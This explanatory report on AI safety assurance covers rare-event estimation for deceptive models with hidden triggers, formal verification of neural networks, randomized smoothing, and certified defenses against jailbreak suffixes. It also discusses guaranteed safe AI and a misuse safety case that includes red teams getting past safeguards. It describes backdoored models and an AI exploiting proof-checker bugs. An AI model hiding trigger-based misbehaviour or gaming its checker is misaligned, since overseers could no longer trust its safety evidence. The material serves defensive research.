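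Parulekar and Liu proposed a new scoring method and a new estimator, which also works on activations. The estimator breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If the activations have a one-in-ten chance of passing each of nine successive thresholds, given that they passed the one before, the chance of passing all nine is one in a billion. When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new estimator beat Wu and Hilton's activation method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the other. When it penalized underestimates much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer worried about catastrophe might prefer that bias, though too many false alarms would make the estimates useless.

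All this work used small models, and the rare event was always a single token, which is a word or part of a word. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, the inputs were strings of tokens drawn independently. The failures that worry developers usually involve long answers or a series of actions, and real inputs contain many correlations. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a message has three unusual features, each found in one message in 5,000. All three occur together in one message in 125 billion if the features are independent, but in one in 5,000 if they always occur together. The model's activations may not show which rate is right, because that depends on what people write.

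Wu and Hilton suggested looking for deceptive models with an input distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input at least a tiny probability. An estimator could then report a risk even if no tester ever saw the model misbehave. In the RSA-2048 example, though, any distribution that people can describe today would give the factors a probability of around one in 10³⁰⁰. Even a perfect estimator would report a risk too small to notice or train against, and the model would still fail once someone published the factors.

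## What formal verification proves about a neural network

Formal verification can cover inputs that no tester could construct, because the software analyzes a whole set of inputs at once without having to produce each one. It now works on some image classifiers and aircraft controllers, but so far it can prove only narrow claims about language models.

### The verification problem

A neural network is a function f that turns an input x into an output f(x). To verify it, someone chooses a set of inputs X and a property P that the outputs should have, and then proves that

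for every x in X, f(x) satisfies P.

An adversarial tester tries to establish the opposite:

for some x in X, f(x) violates P.

Either a property holds for every input in a set, or the set contains a counterexample. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that verification tools, like human testers, look for a counterexample. The tools' search can rule out the whole set, and if they show that no counterexample exists, they have proved the property.

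Researchers have mostly studied local robustness, where X contains every picture whose pixel values all lie within a small distance ε of a given picture's, and P is the property that the classifier still gives the right label. A proof covers all of these variations on the given picture, but no other pictures. In control tasks, X can be a range of real situations. For example, ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, takes five numbers describing the aircraft's situation, and engineers can ask whether its advice is right for every combination within stated ranges.

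### A proof by hand

A simple way to prove such a statement is to follow a whole range of inputs through the network. Take a tiny network with one input x between 0 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1

where ReLU(z), a common building block of neural networks, equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose we want to prove that y is above 0 for every x in the range.

Interval bound propagation works out the lowest and highest values each part of the network could take. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. The lowest possible y therefore seems to be 0 − 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4, and the highest 1 − 0 + 0.1 = 1.1. This range includes negative numbers, so the proof fails.

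In fact y is never negative. It could reach −0.4 only if x were 0 in the first ReLU and 1 in the second. The interval calculation treats the two parts as independent, so it allows combinations that can't happen. Splitting the range at 0.5 removes enough of them:

| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 0.5) | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.4 to 1.1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
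| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 1.1 |

On each half, y is at least 0.1, which completes the proof. The upper bound of 1.1 is still loose, since the true maximum is 0.6, but the proof depends only on the lower bound.

A method is sound if it never reports a proof of something false. The interval calculation is sound even on the first pass, when it can only report "unknown". A method is complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. Intervals alone are incomplete, but they can be used in a complete method called branch-and-bound. This method calculates bounds, splits any piece of the input region where they are too loose, and repeats. If the tool keeps splitting at the points where a ReLU switches on or off, the network eventually becomes a linear formula on each piece, which the tool can solve exactly.

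The number of linear pieces in a network can double with every ReLU that might switch on or off, so 30 of them could mean a billion pieces. The paper that introduced Reluplex, an early exact verifier, proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method is fast in every case, and such a method would also solve many other famously hard problems. For example, someone could write the multiplication of two unknown numbers as a ReLU network and use a fast, complete verifier to find the factors of RSA-2048.

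### Exact and bound-based methods

Exact methods try to settle every case. Reluplex and Marabou treat the network as a set of logical and arithmetic constraints, and other tools use mixed-integer programming, a kind of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. NeuralSAT records combinations of neuron states it has found to be impossible, so it can skip every later case that contains them.

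Bound-based methods are faster but may return "unknown". CROWN gets tighter bounds than interval methods by tracking how each part of the network depends on the original input. In the example, ReLU(x) equals x, and ReLU(x − 0.5) is at most 0.5x. So y is at least x − 0.5x + 0.1 = 0.5x + 0.1, which is never below 0.1. CROWN therefore proves the property in one pass, without splitting.

The difference grows with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals for some of CROWN's intermediate steps to save memory, the final bounds changed by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one. They were still sound, but bounds that loose rarely prove anything useful.

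The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines the two approaches. It first adjusts the slopes of its straight lines to tighten the bounds. If the bounds are still too loose, it uses branch-and-bound, handling thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Researchers compare their verification tools every year in a public competition, VNN-COMP. Each question consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won the main track by answering 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%. α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen,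 Ladner and colleagues, 2025), which ranked seven tools, compared with 13 in 2026. Vibecheck came second in 2026. A team at Stony Brook University had built it in two months, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8.

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on four of the 2026 problem sets.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs covered | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight variables | 139 | 47 | 0 |
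| Small vision transformers | Up to 76,000 | Every pixel value changed by up to 1/255 of the full range | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | Up to 1.8 million | Every pixel value changed by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 units | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to anything from one pixel to the whole picture | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verification has become much faster on the ACAS Xu benchmark. Some of its problems originally took days and others never finished, but three tools can now solve each of the 186 problems within a time limit of about two minutes.

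The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is about 1,800 times the size of the larger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN answered every question about VGG-16. If the set of inputs is small enough, most of a network's ReLUs stay either on or off for the whole set, so the verifier has few ReLUs to split into separate cases. Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, also contain operations that are harder to bound tightly than ReLU. The two transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make verification feasible.

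Larger networks still take more memory to verify. Vorobyov and Ilyushin verified a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. Its main weights take up about 4 gigabytes, but checking a batch of 2,048 inputs took nearly 27 gigabytes on one processor.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One of the competition's classifiers, trained to withstand changes of 2/255 to every pixel value, labels 83.5% of ordinary test pictures correctly and is provably robust on 66.0%. A network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8/255 labels 57.2% correctly and is provably robust on 35.5%. α,β-CROWN still failed to settle about 5% of 60,000 questions about six networks trained this way within 1,000 seconds per question.

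A certificate's reliability also depends on the software that produced it. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. Other errors can go unnoticed, because the organisers penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The designers of the vision transformer problem set had already removed most cases in which an attack could find a counterexample, so a faulty tool that always answered "proved" could score full marks there. ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions in that set, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Those proofs may well be correct, but ACT received ten penalties on other problem sets.

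Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the numbers they calculate, so a network running on a real machine may behave slightly differently from the network in the proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that none of their rules can settle the closest cases independently of the software that runs the network. They eventually want verification tools to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

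### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids most of the difficulty of analysing a large network by changing the classifier. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the original network on them, and gives the most common answer. If an attacker alters the picture slightly, the noisy copies are drawn from nearly the same distribution as before, so the share of copies that get each answer can't change much.

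*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves exactly how large a change the smoothed classifier can withstand. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. No change smaller than the radius R can alter the answer, where

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 because 99% of a normal distribution lies below 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The runner-up's probability can't exceed 1 − p_A, and substituting that value gives a simpler radius that is still safe, as *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) points out:

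R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The size of an attacker's change, for comparison with this radius, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.16 covers any change to a single value. In a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, it also covers changing all 3,072 values by about 0.02 each. In a picture with 150,528 values, like those VGG-16 classifies, changing every value by 0.003 already reaches the radius.

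The theorem is exact, but nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network. The software estimates it from a sample of noisy copies, and an unrepresentative sample could make the estimate too high. The software therefore uses a lower limit on p_A that holds with a stated confidence. If 300 noisy copies all get the same label, then by the rule of three p_A is at least 99% with 95% confidence, so the radius of 1.16 also holds with 95% confidence. Making the same claim with 99.9% confidence requires about 690 copies that all get the same label.

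This sampling avoids the problems that weaken a clean run of adversarial tests. The software draws the noise itself, so the samples are independent and come from the right distribution. The theorem holds even if the attacker chooses the worst change within the radius. But the radius grows slowly with more samples. If a thousand copies all agree, the radius is about 1.37 at 95% confidence, and if a hundred thousand agree, it is about 2.0.

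### Certificates for language models

A small change to every pixel leaves a picture looking the same, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Most certificates for language models therefore cover only attacks that add or replace a limited number of characters or tokens.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) introduced erase-and-check. Suppose a filter flags a harmful request, and an attacker adds up to d tokens to get it through. Erase-and-check deletes up to d tokens from the incoming message in every way the certificate covers, and runs the filter on the full message and each shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the system blocks the message. One of the shortened versions must be the original request, so the attack fails.

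The method has three versions, which cover tokens added at the end, in one block anywhere, or scattered through the message. Checking for up to 20 tokens at the end takes 21 runs of the filter, while checking a 30-token message for up to three scattered tokens takes 4,526. Running time is the method's main limitation, and each extra check could also block a harmless message by mistake. The certificate covers only requests that the filter would block without the added tokens. It doesn't apply to the example of the weapon filter that misses one odd wording, because the attacker hasn't added anything to a blocked request.

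SmoothLLM adapts smoothing to text. It makes N copies of a message, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the results. If each copy independently has a probability α of not producing a jailbreak, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, this comes to 99.4%.

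The formal statement in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) covers a harmful request followed by an added string, and assumes that the string stops working once k or more of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this assumption rarely holds, because the success rate of known attacks fell gradually as more characters changed instead of dropping straight to zero. Its replacement certificate assumes only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes, with ε based on tests of existing attacks. This is more realistic, but the guarantee then depends on future attacks being as fragile as the ones already tested, and an attacker who knows about the defence has good reason to look for one that survives more changes.

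*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes a defense whose certificate doesn't depend on an assumption about how fragile an attack is. The defense sorts a message's tokens into structural and "semantic" tokens, makes copies of the message that each keep a random selection of the semantic tokens, and has a model judge whether each copy is harmful. The certificate covers changes to at most R semantic tokens, at a stated level of statistical confidence.

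Suppose a message has 100 semantic tokens, each copy keeps 20, and the model judges 99% of copies harmful. An attacker who changes two tokens affects only the copies that include at least one of them, about 36%, so at least about 63% of copies are still judged harmful. Changing three tokens affects about 49%, which could leave just under half the copies judged harmful, so the guarantee covers at most two changed tokens (R = 2). If each copy kept fewer tokens, the attacker's changes would appear in fewer copies, but the model would have to detect a harmful request from less of its text. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the whole request, because that changes far more than two tokens.

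Some researchers have tried to cover rewording. In VNN-COMP's safeNLP problems, a language model turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of 30 numbers that represents its meaning, and a small network classifies the embedding. One of the two datasets is about recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other is about medical questions. The designers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box containing all their embeddings. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 boxes safe and finding counterexamples in the other 662.

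A proof about a box in embedding space covers every sentence whose embedding falls inside it, including sentences nobody has written. But the embedding of a new rewording may fall outside the box, and nobody has verified the language model that produces the embeddings. Counterexamples are also hard to interpret, because a point inside the box may not correspond to any sentence.

Bound-based methods also struggle with long texts. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) studied small changes to the embedding of a single token in recurrent networks, an older type that reads text one token at a time. In two common designs, moving that token from just before the end of the text to 128 tokens earlier reduced the largest change that intervals could certify to a thousandth of its size or less. The certified change did not shrink this sharply in some simpler recurrent designs,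 so the choice of architecture can make a network much easier to verify.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the model

A proof can be much shorter if it uses knowledge of how the network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested this on small one-layer transformers that had learned to pick the largest of K numbers. The goal was to prove a lower bound on accuracy, such as "the model is right on at least 90% of lists".

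One way to verify a network that takes a list of numbers is to run it on every possible list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million lists, and running them all gives the network's exact accuracy. Each extra number multiplies the count by 64, so this soon becomes impossible.

Suppose researchers have found that a model pays most attention to the largest number in its input and then copies it. They could check that the model attends more to the larger number in each of the 4,096 possible pairs, check that it copies each number correctly, and combine the results. This takes far less computation than checking every possible input. But the explanation is only approximately true, so the researchers must assume that everything it leaves out reduces accuracy as much as possible. The accuracy they can prove may therefore be much lower than the model's real accuracy.

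Short proofs tend to give loose bounds. Researchers can tighten the bound by checking more cases individually, which lengthens the proof, or by finding a more accurate explanation, which leaves less to worst-case assumptions. Gross and colleagues found that the tightness of the bound could therefore measure how faithful an explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for that purpose and cites two later groups that have used it.

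The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Each part of the model deviates slightly from the explanation, without a pattern that could be used in a proof. These errors may largely cancel out, but a proof has to count them as if they all pushed towards the wrong answer, much as intervals do. The problem is likely to be worse in larger models, which have more parts. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might replace worst-case assumptions with estimates of typical behaviour, as ARC is trying to do, although the result would no longer be a proof. Even a tight bound on accuracy covers only average-case performance.

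Later researchers have applied proofs to parts of larger models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) took a model about the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and replaced some of its components with short programs that are easier to check. It then verified a small circuit that closes quotation marks. The proof covers that circuit on a specified list of 1,280 prompts, not everything the model might write.

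In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied the simplified networks that researchers use as stand-ins when they interpret a language model. For a single layer of GPT-2, they proved limits on how far a stand-in could differ from the real computation under a set of changes that covers replacing words with synonyms. Training the stand-in with verification in mind lowered the limit by about 90%.

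They could not link the layers into a proof about the whole model, because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". For such a proof, every possible output of one layer must fall within the set of inputs that the next layer's proof covers. In one layer they examined, that set was about five times too small. The model may also have to become more robust before anyone can prove that it is. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed the model's next-token prediction in 21% of cases, so no verifier could prove the model robust to synonyms in those cases.

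## Testing and proof compared

Verification tools can prove that small changes to an input don't change a network's answer. Developers usually want to know something different, which is whether a system will do harm. For example, Redwood's story filter was meant to reject any sentence in which a character is injured. Proving that small changes to a sentence don't change the filter's answer would not show that the answer is correct.

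### Two claims about one filter

Twenty skilled people with good tools might spend a total of 500 hours looking for a snippet in which someone is injured that still passes a better version of that filter, and find none. By the rule of three, people like them should then succeed less than once every 167 hours.

A verifier then takes 1,000 snippets that people have judged injurious and that the filter rejects. It proves that the filter still rejects each one after an attacker replaces any two words.

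| | Testing | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Property | No accepted snippet injures anyone, in the opinion of human judges | The filter's verdict stays the same |
| Inputs covered | The snippets people tried, and others like them by inference | Every two-word variation on 1,000 snippets |
| Assumptions | The judges recognise injuries, and later attackers resemble the testers | The proof is correct, and the network runs as the proof describes it |
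| Attacker | As able and well equipped as the testers | Unlimited skill and time, but only two words to change |
| What would show the claim wrong | Repeated successes that take much less than 167 hours each | One accepted variation, which would reveal an error in the proof or the software |

The proof covers far more text than anyone could type. If a snippet has 100 words and the attacker can replace up to two of them with any words from a vocabulary of 50,000, each snippet has about 12 trillion variations. But the garden scene in which a man's eyes explode is probably not within two words of any of the 1,000 snippets, so the filter could accept it and the certificate would still be true.

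The certificate also requires the wrong behaviour on some of the inputs it covers. If an attacker changes "The knife cut her hand" to "The knife missed her hand", the sentence no longer describes an injury. A filter that classified both sentences correctly would give them different labels, and so would not qualify for the certificate. Allowing only synonym substitutions would help, but someone would then have to decide which words are interchangeable in every context.

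### The specification gap

Proving directly that no accepted snippet contains an injury would require a mathematical definition of injury. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) calls harm a vague predicate, because people disagree in borderline cases about whether someone has been harmed. Redwood's labellers disagreed about a tenth of the adversarial snippets, even with a written definition.

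A list of forbidden words would be precise but would miss injuries that are only implied. Proxies like this tend to fail once a system is trained to satisfy them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, a story model trained against the list could learn to describe injuries in other words.

Another option is to let a second neural network define injury. The proof would then show that the filter agrees with that network, and any injury both networks miss would still get through. Dalrymple and colleagues place specifications with learned parts like this in the middle of a scale that runs from no specification to a complete encoding of everything people want.

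Testers don't need a definition that a computer can use, because they can show each snippet to a person. But this means their direct evidence covers only snippets that somebody has read.

### Random tests of C compilers

Researchers have tested ordinary software that other people had already verified, and their results provide evidence about how proof and testing work in practice. A compiler translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, and a faulty one can silently turn correct code into a program that gives wrong answers. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs.

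"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 bugs, found by compiling each test program with several compilers and comparing the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so nobody had to work out the right answer in advance. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, mistranslated a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so that it returned "true".

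CompCert was different because its developers had proved much of it correct. Csmith exposed six mistranslations in CompCert's front end, an early stage that the proof did not cover. Two more bugs came from the proof's description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's verified middle stages, although they tested CompCert for about six years of processor time. Every other compiler had bugs in its middle stages.

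Those six years would be weaker evidence without the proof. According to Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020), Csmith eventually seemed to stop finding new bugs in GCC and LLVM, two popular compilers. Other methods then found many more, because Csmith's random programs never exercised some parts of those compilers. CompCert's proof also covers programs that Csmith would never generate.

### Bugs at the edges of a proof

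Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. In more than eight months, they found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules the servers follow to stay in agreement. By contrast, one year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs.

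They did find 16 bugs elsewhere.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data |
| Specification | 2 | The specification did not require servers to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the proving software crashed, a build tool approved any program, even one that asserted something false |

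To demonstrate the gap in the specification, the researchers changed seven lines of code to stop the program from catching duplicate requests. The altered program still passed verification. The original developers did not consider this a bug, because their idea of correctness didn't include handling each request only once. So even experts on ordinary software can disagree about what a specification should require.

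One of the 11 bugs in the first row crashed a server running code generated from a verified program. The server ran out of stack space, a kind of working memory, if another server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof was correct, but it didn't rule out this crash because it didn't model memory.

These studies don't show that proof is the best use of a limited budget. Derek Jones (2017) objected on a system safety mailing list that a fair comparison would determine which technique gives the most reliable software for the same resources. The verified systems were also research prototypes with far fewer features than the unverified ones, so Fonseca and colleagues declined to compare total bug counts.

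Most of the bugs were in a few hundred lines at the boundary of the verified code, so people who rely on proofs can learn where to look for trouble. A testing kit aimed at that boundary detected 13 of the 16. AI safeguards can also fail at their boundaries, as when an error in the software around Anthropic's 2025 classifiers let a short stretch of text past them. For testers, the lesson is that a proof can eliminate a class of faults that keeps reappearing in mature, heavily tested software.

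### The case for proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that proof is the only reliable way to control AI systems more capable than people. Nobody can anticipate every trick such a system might find, but even the most intelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible.

Proofs are also much easier to check than to find. One program that checks mathematical proofs is only 300 lines long. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write a program and a proof that the program is safe, as long as they trusted the checker. They would keep control of the specification, and the AI would not write the checker.

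The plan mostly avoids verifying large neural networks. AI would discover useful algorithms, and interpretability tools or AI programmers would turn them into ordinary code that is easier to verify. Protected hardware would then run only code with a valid proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation that fits the axioms. Computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a capable adversary may find.

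This is less useful to a developer than it sounds, because a proof can exist and still be too long for anyone to produce. A list of every multiplication would have been such a proof for Dijkstra's multiplying machine. Failing to find a proof is therefore not evidence of a flaw.

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a broader family of proposals. They argue that testers can miss serious failures and that a later attacker may be more skilled. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, they note, and users got around its safeguards within a day of release. Their alternative has three parts:

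- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or proves a limit on the probability that it won't.

For a self-driving car, the world model would describe roads, weather and other drivers, and the specification would be rules about driving and collisions. For the story system, the world model would have to describe how readers interpret sentences. Verifying a network by itself can only connect inputs to outputs, so a world model is needed to connect those outputs to their consequences.

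Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale that puts informal testing at level 1, automated red-teaming at level 4 and a proved limit on the probability of failure at level 9. They think strong guarantees require level 8 or above.

The guarantee also weakens as the world model becomes less reliable. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system proved safe for n steps in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least

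(1 − ε)ⁿ

If a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each step, its chance of avoiding failure is about 90% over 1,000 steps but only 37% over 10,000. One remedy is to approve the system for a short period and verify it again before it continues.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this without proving that any bridge could never fall, so the example is a better argument for good models than for formal proof.

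### Modelling the physical world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the harms people fear happen in the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. The tool checked for certain faults in the code, but it could not show that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would still leave a failure rate of about 40%.

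Proving safety is even harder in biology. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, Dickson argues, someone would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The buyer of a DNA synthesiser would also have to confirm that the machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot make such a check.

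A commenter under Dickson's essay called parts of this argument a straw man. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, among other things, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain named pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a body. The correction is fair, but a list of named pathogens doesn't cover new ones, just as a list of forbidden sentences wouldn't cover every sentence that could lead to injury. Martinez Suñe replied that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, since the specification can allow a small probability of harm.

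*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the guaranteed safe AI paper's co-authors, gives a fuller reply, arguing that a world model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is enough to prove that a part which melts at 80 won't melt. Developers could also monitor the system while it runs and switch to a simpler backup controller if events depart from the model.

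A model with a wide margin works well for temperatures, where the margin causes few problems. A commenter on the reply asked how anyone would build such a model of human psychology. For the story system, the model would have to cover every interpretation a reader might reasonably make. "He lay still" implies sleep in one story and death in another, so a cautious enough system would reject many harmless sentences.

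Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the original paper, called the proposal "vaporware". Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates discuss the approach's feasibility with well-understood, closed domains in mind, but justify its importance by saying that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. That is a fair criticism of some of the broader claims. Hatfield-Dodds also said that monitoring would be pointless if anyone believed there was a guarantee. That goes too far, because a proof depends on assumptions, and a monitor can detect when one of them stops being true.

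*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof based on current physics could lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro answered that known physical laws describe everything in ordinary human experience. Another commenter replied that nobody could use those laws alone to predict in detail how water freezes under pressure. The difficulty of predicting complex behavior from known laws is a bigger problem for world models than future changes in physical theory, because engineers need reliable models of whole machines and people.

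### Specifying harm to everything else

Even with a complete model of the world, developers would still have to decide what to prove. Another commenter in the same discussion gave an example that involves only software. Developers may be able to prove that a program always follows its own specification. It is much harder to prove that the program will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, because the specification would have to describe everything that could be harmed and every way of harming it.

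Omohundro replied that the aim was to protect infrastructure, for example by proving that attackers of a specified kind cannot extract a secret key. Developers can state such goals precisely, so his reply largely answers the objection. It also narrows what proof is meant to guarantee, because a proof that a computer keeps its keys secret doesn't show that an AI system running on it will give harmless advice.

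Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental as well as practical, partly because even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete. That result alone isn't decisive, since verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, yet tools solve thousands of those problems.

### What AI-written proofs change

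In 2024 Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD by 2026. AI has since gone further. In 2026 it solved famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, with computer-checked proofs. This matters for software because labour has always been one of the main obstacles to verifying it. Tegmark and Omohundro described building and verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, as a gargantuan effort. If AI can do most of that work, developers can verify much more code.

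Mathematicians agree on what a famous conjecture claims, even if they don't know whether it is true. There is no agreed statement of what "no character is injured" means, so even a perfect theorem prover would have nothing to prove. Dickson made this point in 2024, arguing that AI would help much more with proving than with modelling or specifying.

AI can also help people write specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to find cases where two candidate specifications disagree. Given two definitions of injury, an AI system could write snippets that count as injurious under only one of them, and people could decide which definition classified each snippet correctly. The chosen definition would have passed these tests, but it could still fail on a snippet that nobody had considered.

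The proof checker also matters more when proofs are easy to produce. Training an AI system to produce proofs that the checker accepts would reward it for exploiting bugs in the checker, such as the one that let incorrect programs through. This is a good reason to keep the checker small and not to let AI write it.

### Using proof and testing together

The story system's developers could use proof for its ordinary code and testing for its classifier. They could try to prove that no sentence reaches a reader unless the classifier has scored that exact sentence below the cut-off. This property is precise, and the program involved is short. It generates a sentence, checks its score and tries again up to 100 times. The classifier could still give an injurious sentence a low score, so testers would search for such sentences.

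Testers would also attack the proof's assumptions. They could check whether the text on the reader's screen is always the text the classifier scored, and what happens if the classifier crashes or the computer runs out of memory. Fonseca and colleagues recommend deliberately breaking a program to see whether the verifier detects the fault. Here, a developer could remove the score check from the hundredth attempt. If the proof still passed, the specification or the verifier would be faulty.

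Tests can also help estimate how often several safeguards will fail together. If two filters each miss one injurious snippet in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one snippet in a million. But their mistakes may well be correlated, because the same odd wording can defeat both. Testers can measure this by running the snippets that one filter missed through the other.

Some critics support this more limited role for proof. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds broadly favoured using AI to build verified software but denied that it could replace other work on AI safety.

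### From red-team effort to a risk estimate

Developers can combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two forms. The developer of a weak model can argue that the model isn't capable of serious harm. Once a model has dangerous abilities, the developer has to argue that the safeguards are good enough.

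*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such an argument for a hypothetical AI assistant. The attackers have little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer wants to show that the assistant adds less than a chosen amount, T, to the harm these attackers are expected to cause.

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what such an attacker would need to ask.
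2. Each member of a red team tries to get the requests answered. The developer records how many requests each person has fulfilled after each amount of time, and grades the answers against those of the same model without safeguards.
3. The developer adds time for banned accounts. The testers keep their accounts, but each ban they would have received adds the time that a separate team needed to get past the identity checks.
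4. The developer combines the results and extrapolates them to longer periods.
5. An "uplift model" converts the extra time into an estimate of added harm.
6. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimate is below T. Testing continues after release, and the developer must act before the forecast risk exceeds T.

The uplift model requires estimates of how long people will keep trying and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. The numbers below are invented for illustration. In this example, getting past the safeguards takes eight weeks, so someone willing to spend 12 weeks has only four left to use the assistant's help.

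| Time people will spend | People per year | Chance of success without the assistant | With an unguarded assistant | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 900 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 12 weeks | 90 | 0.01% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50 weeks | 10 | 1% | 5% | 4.5% |
| **Expected successful attacks per year** | | **0.11** | **2.30** | **0.54** |

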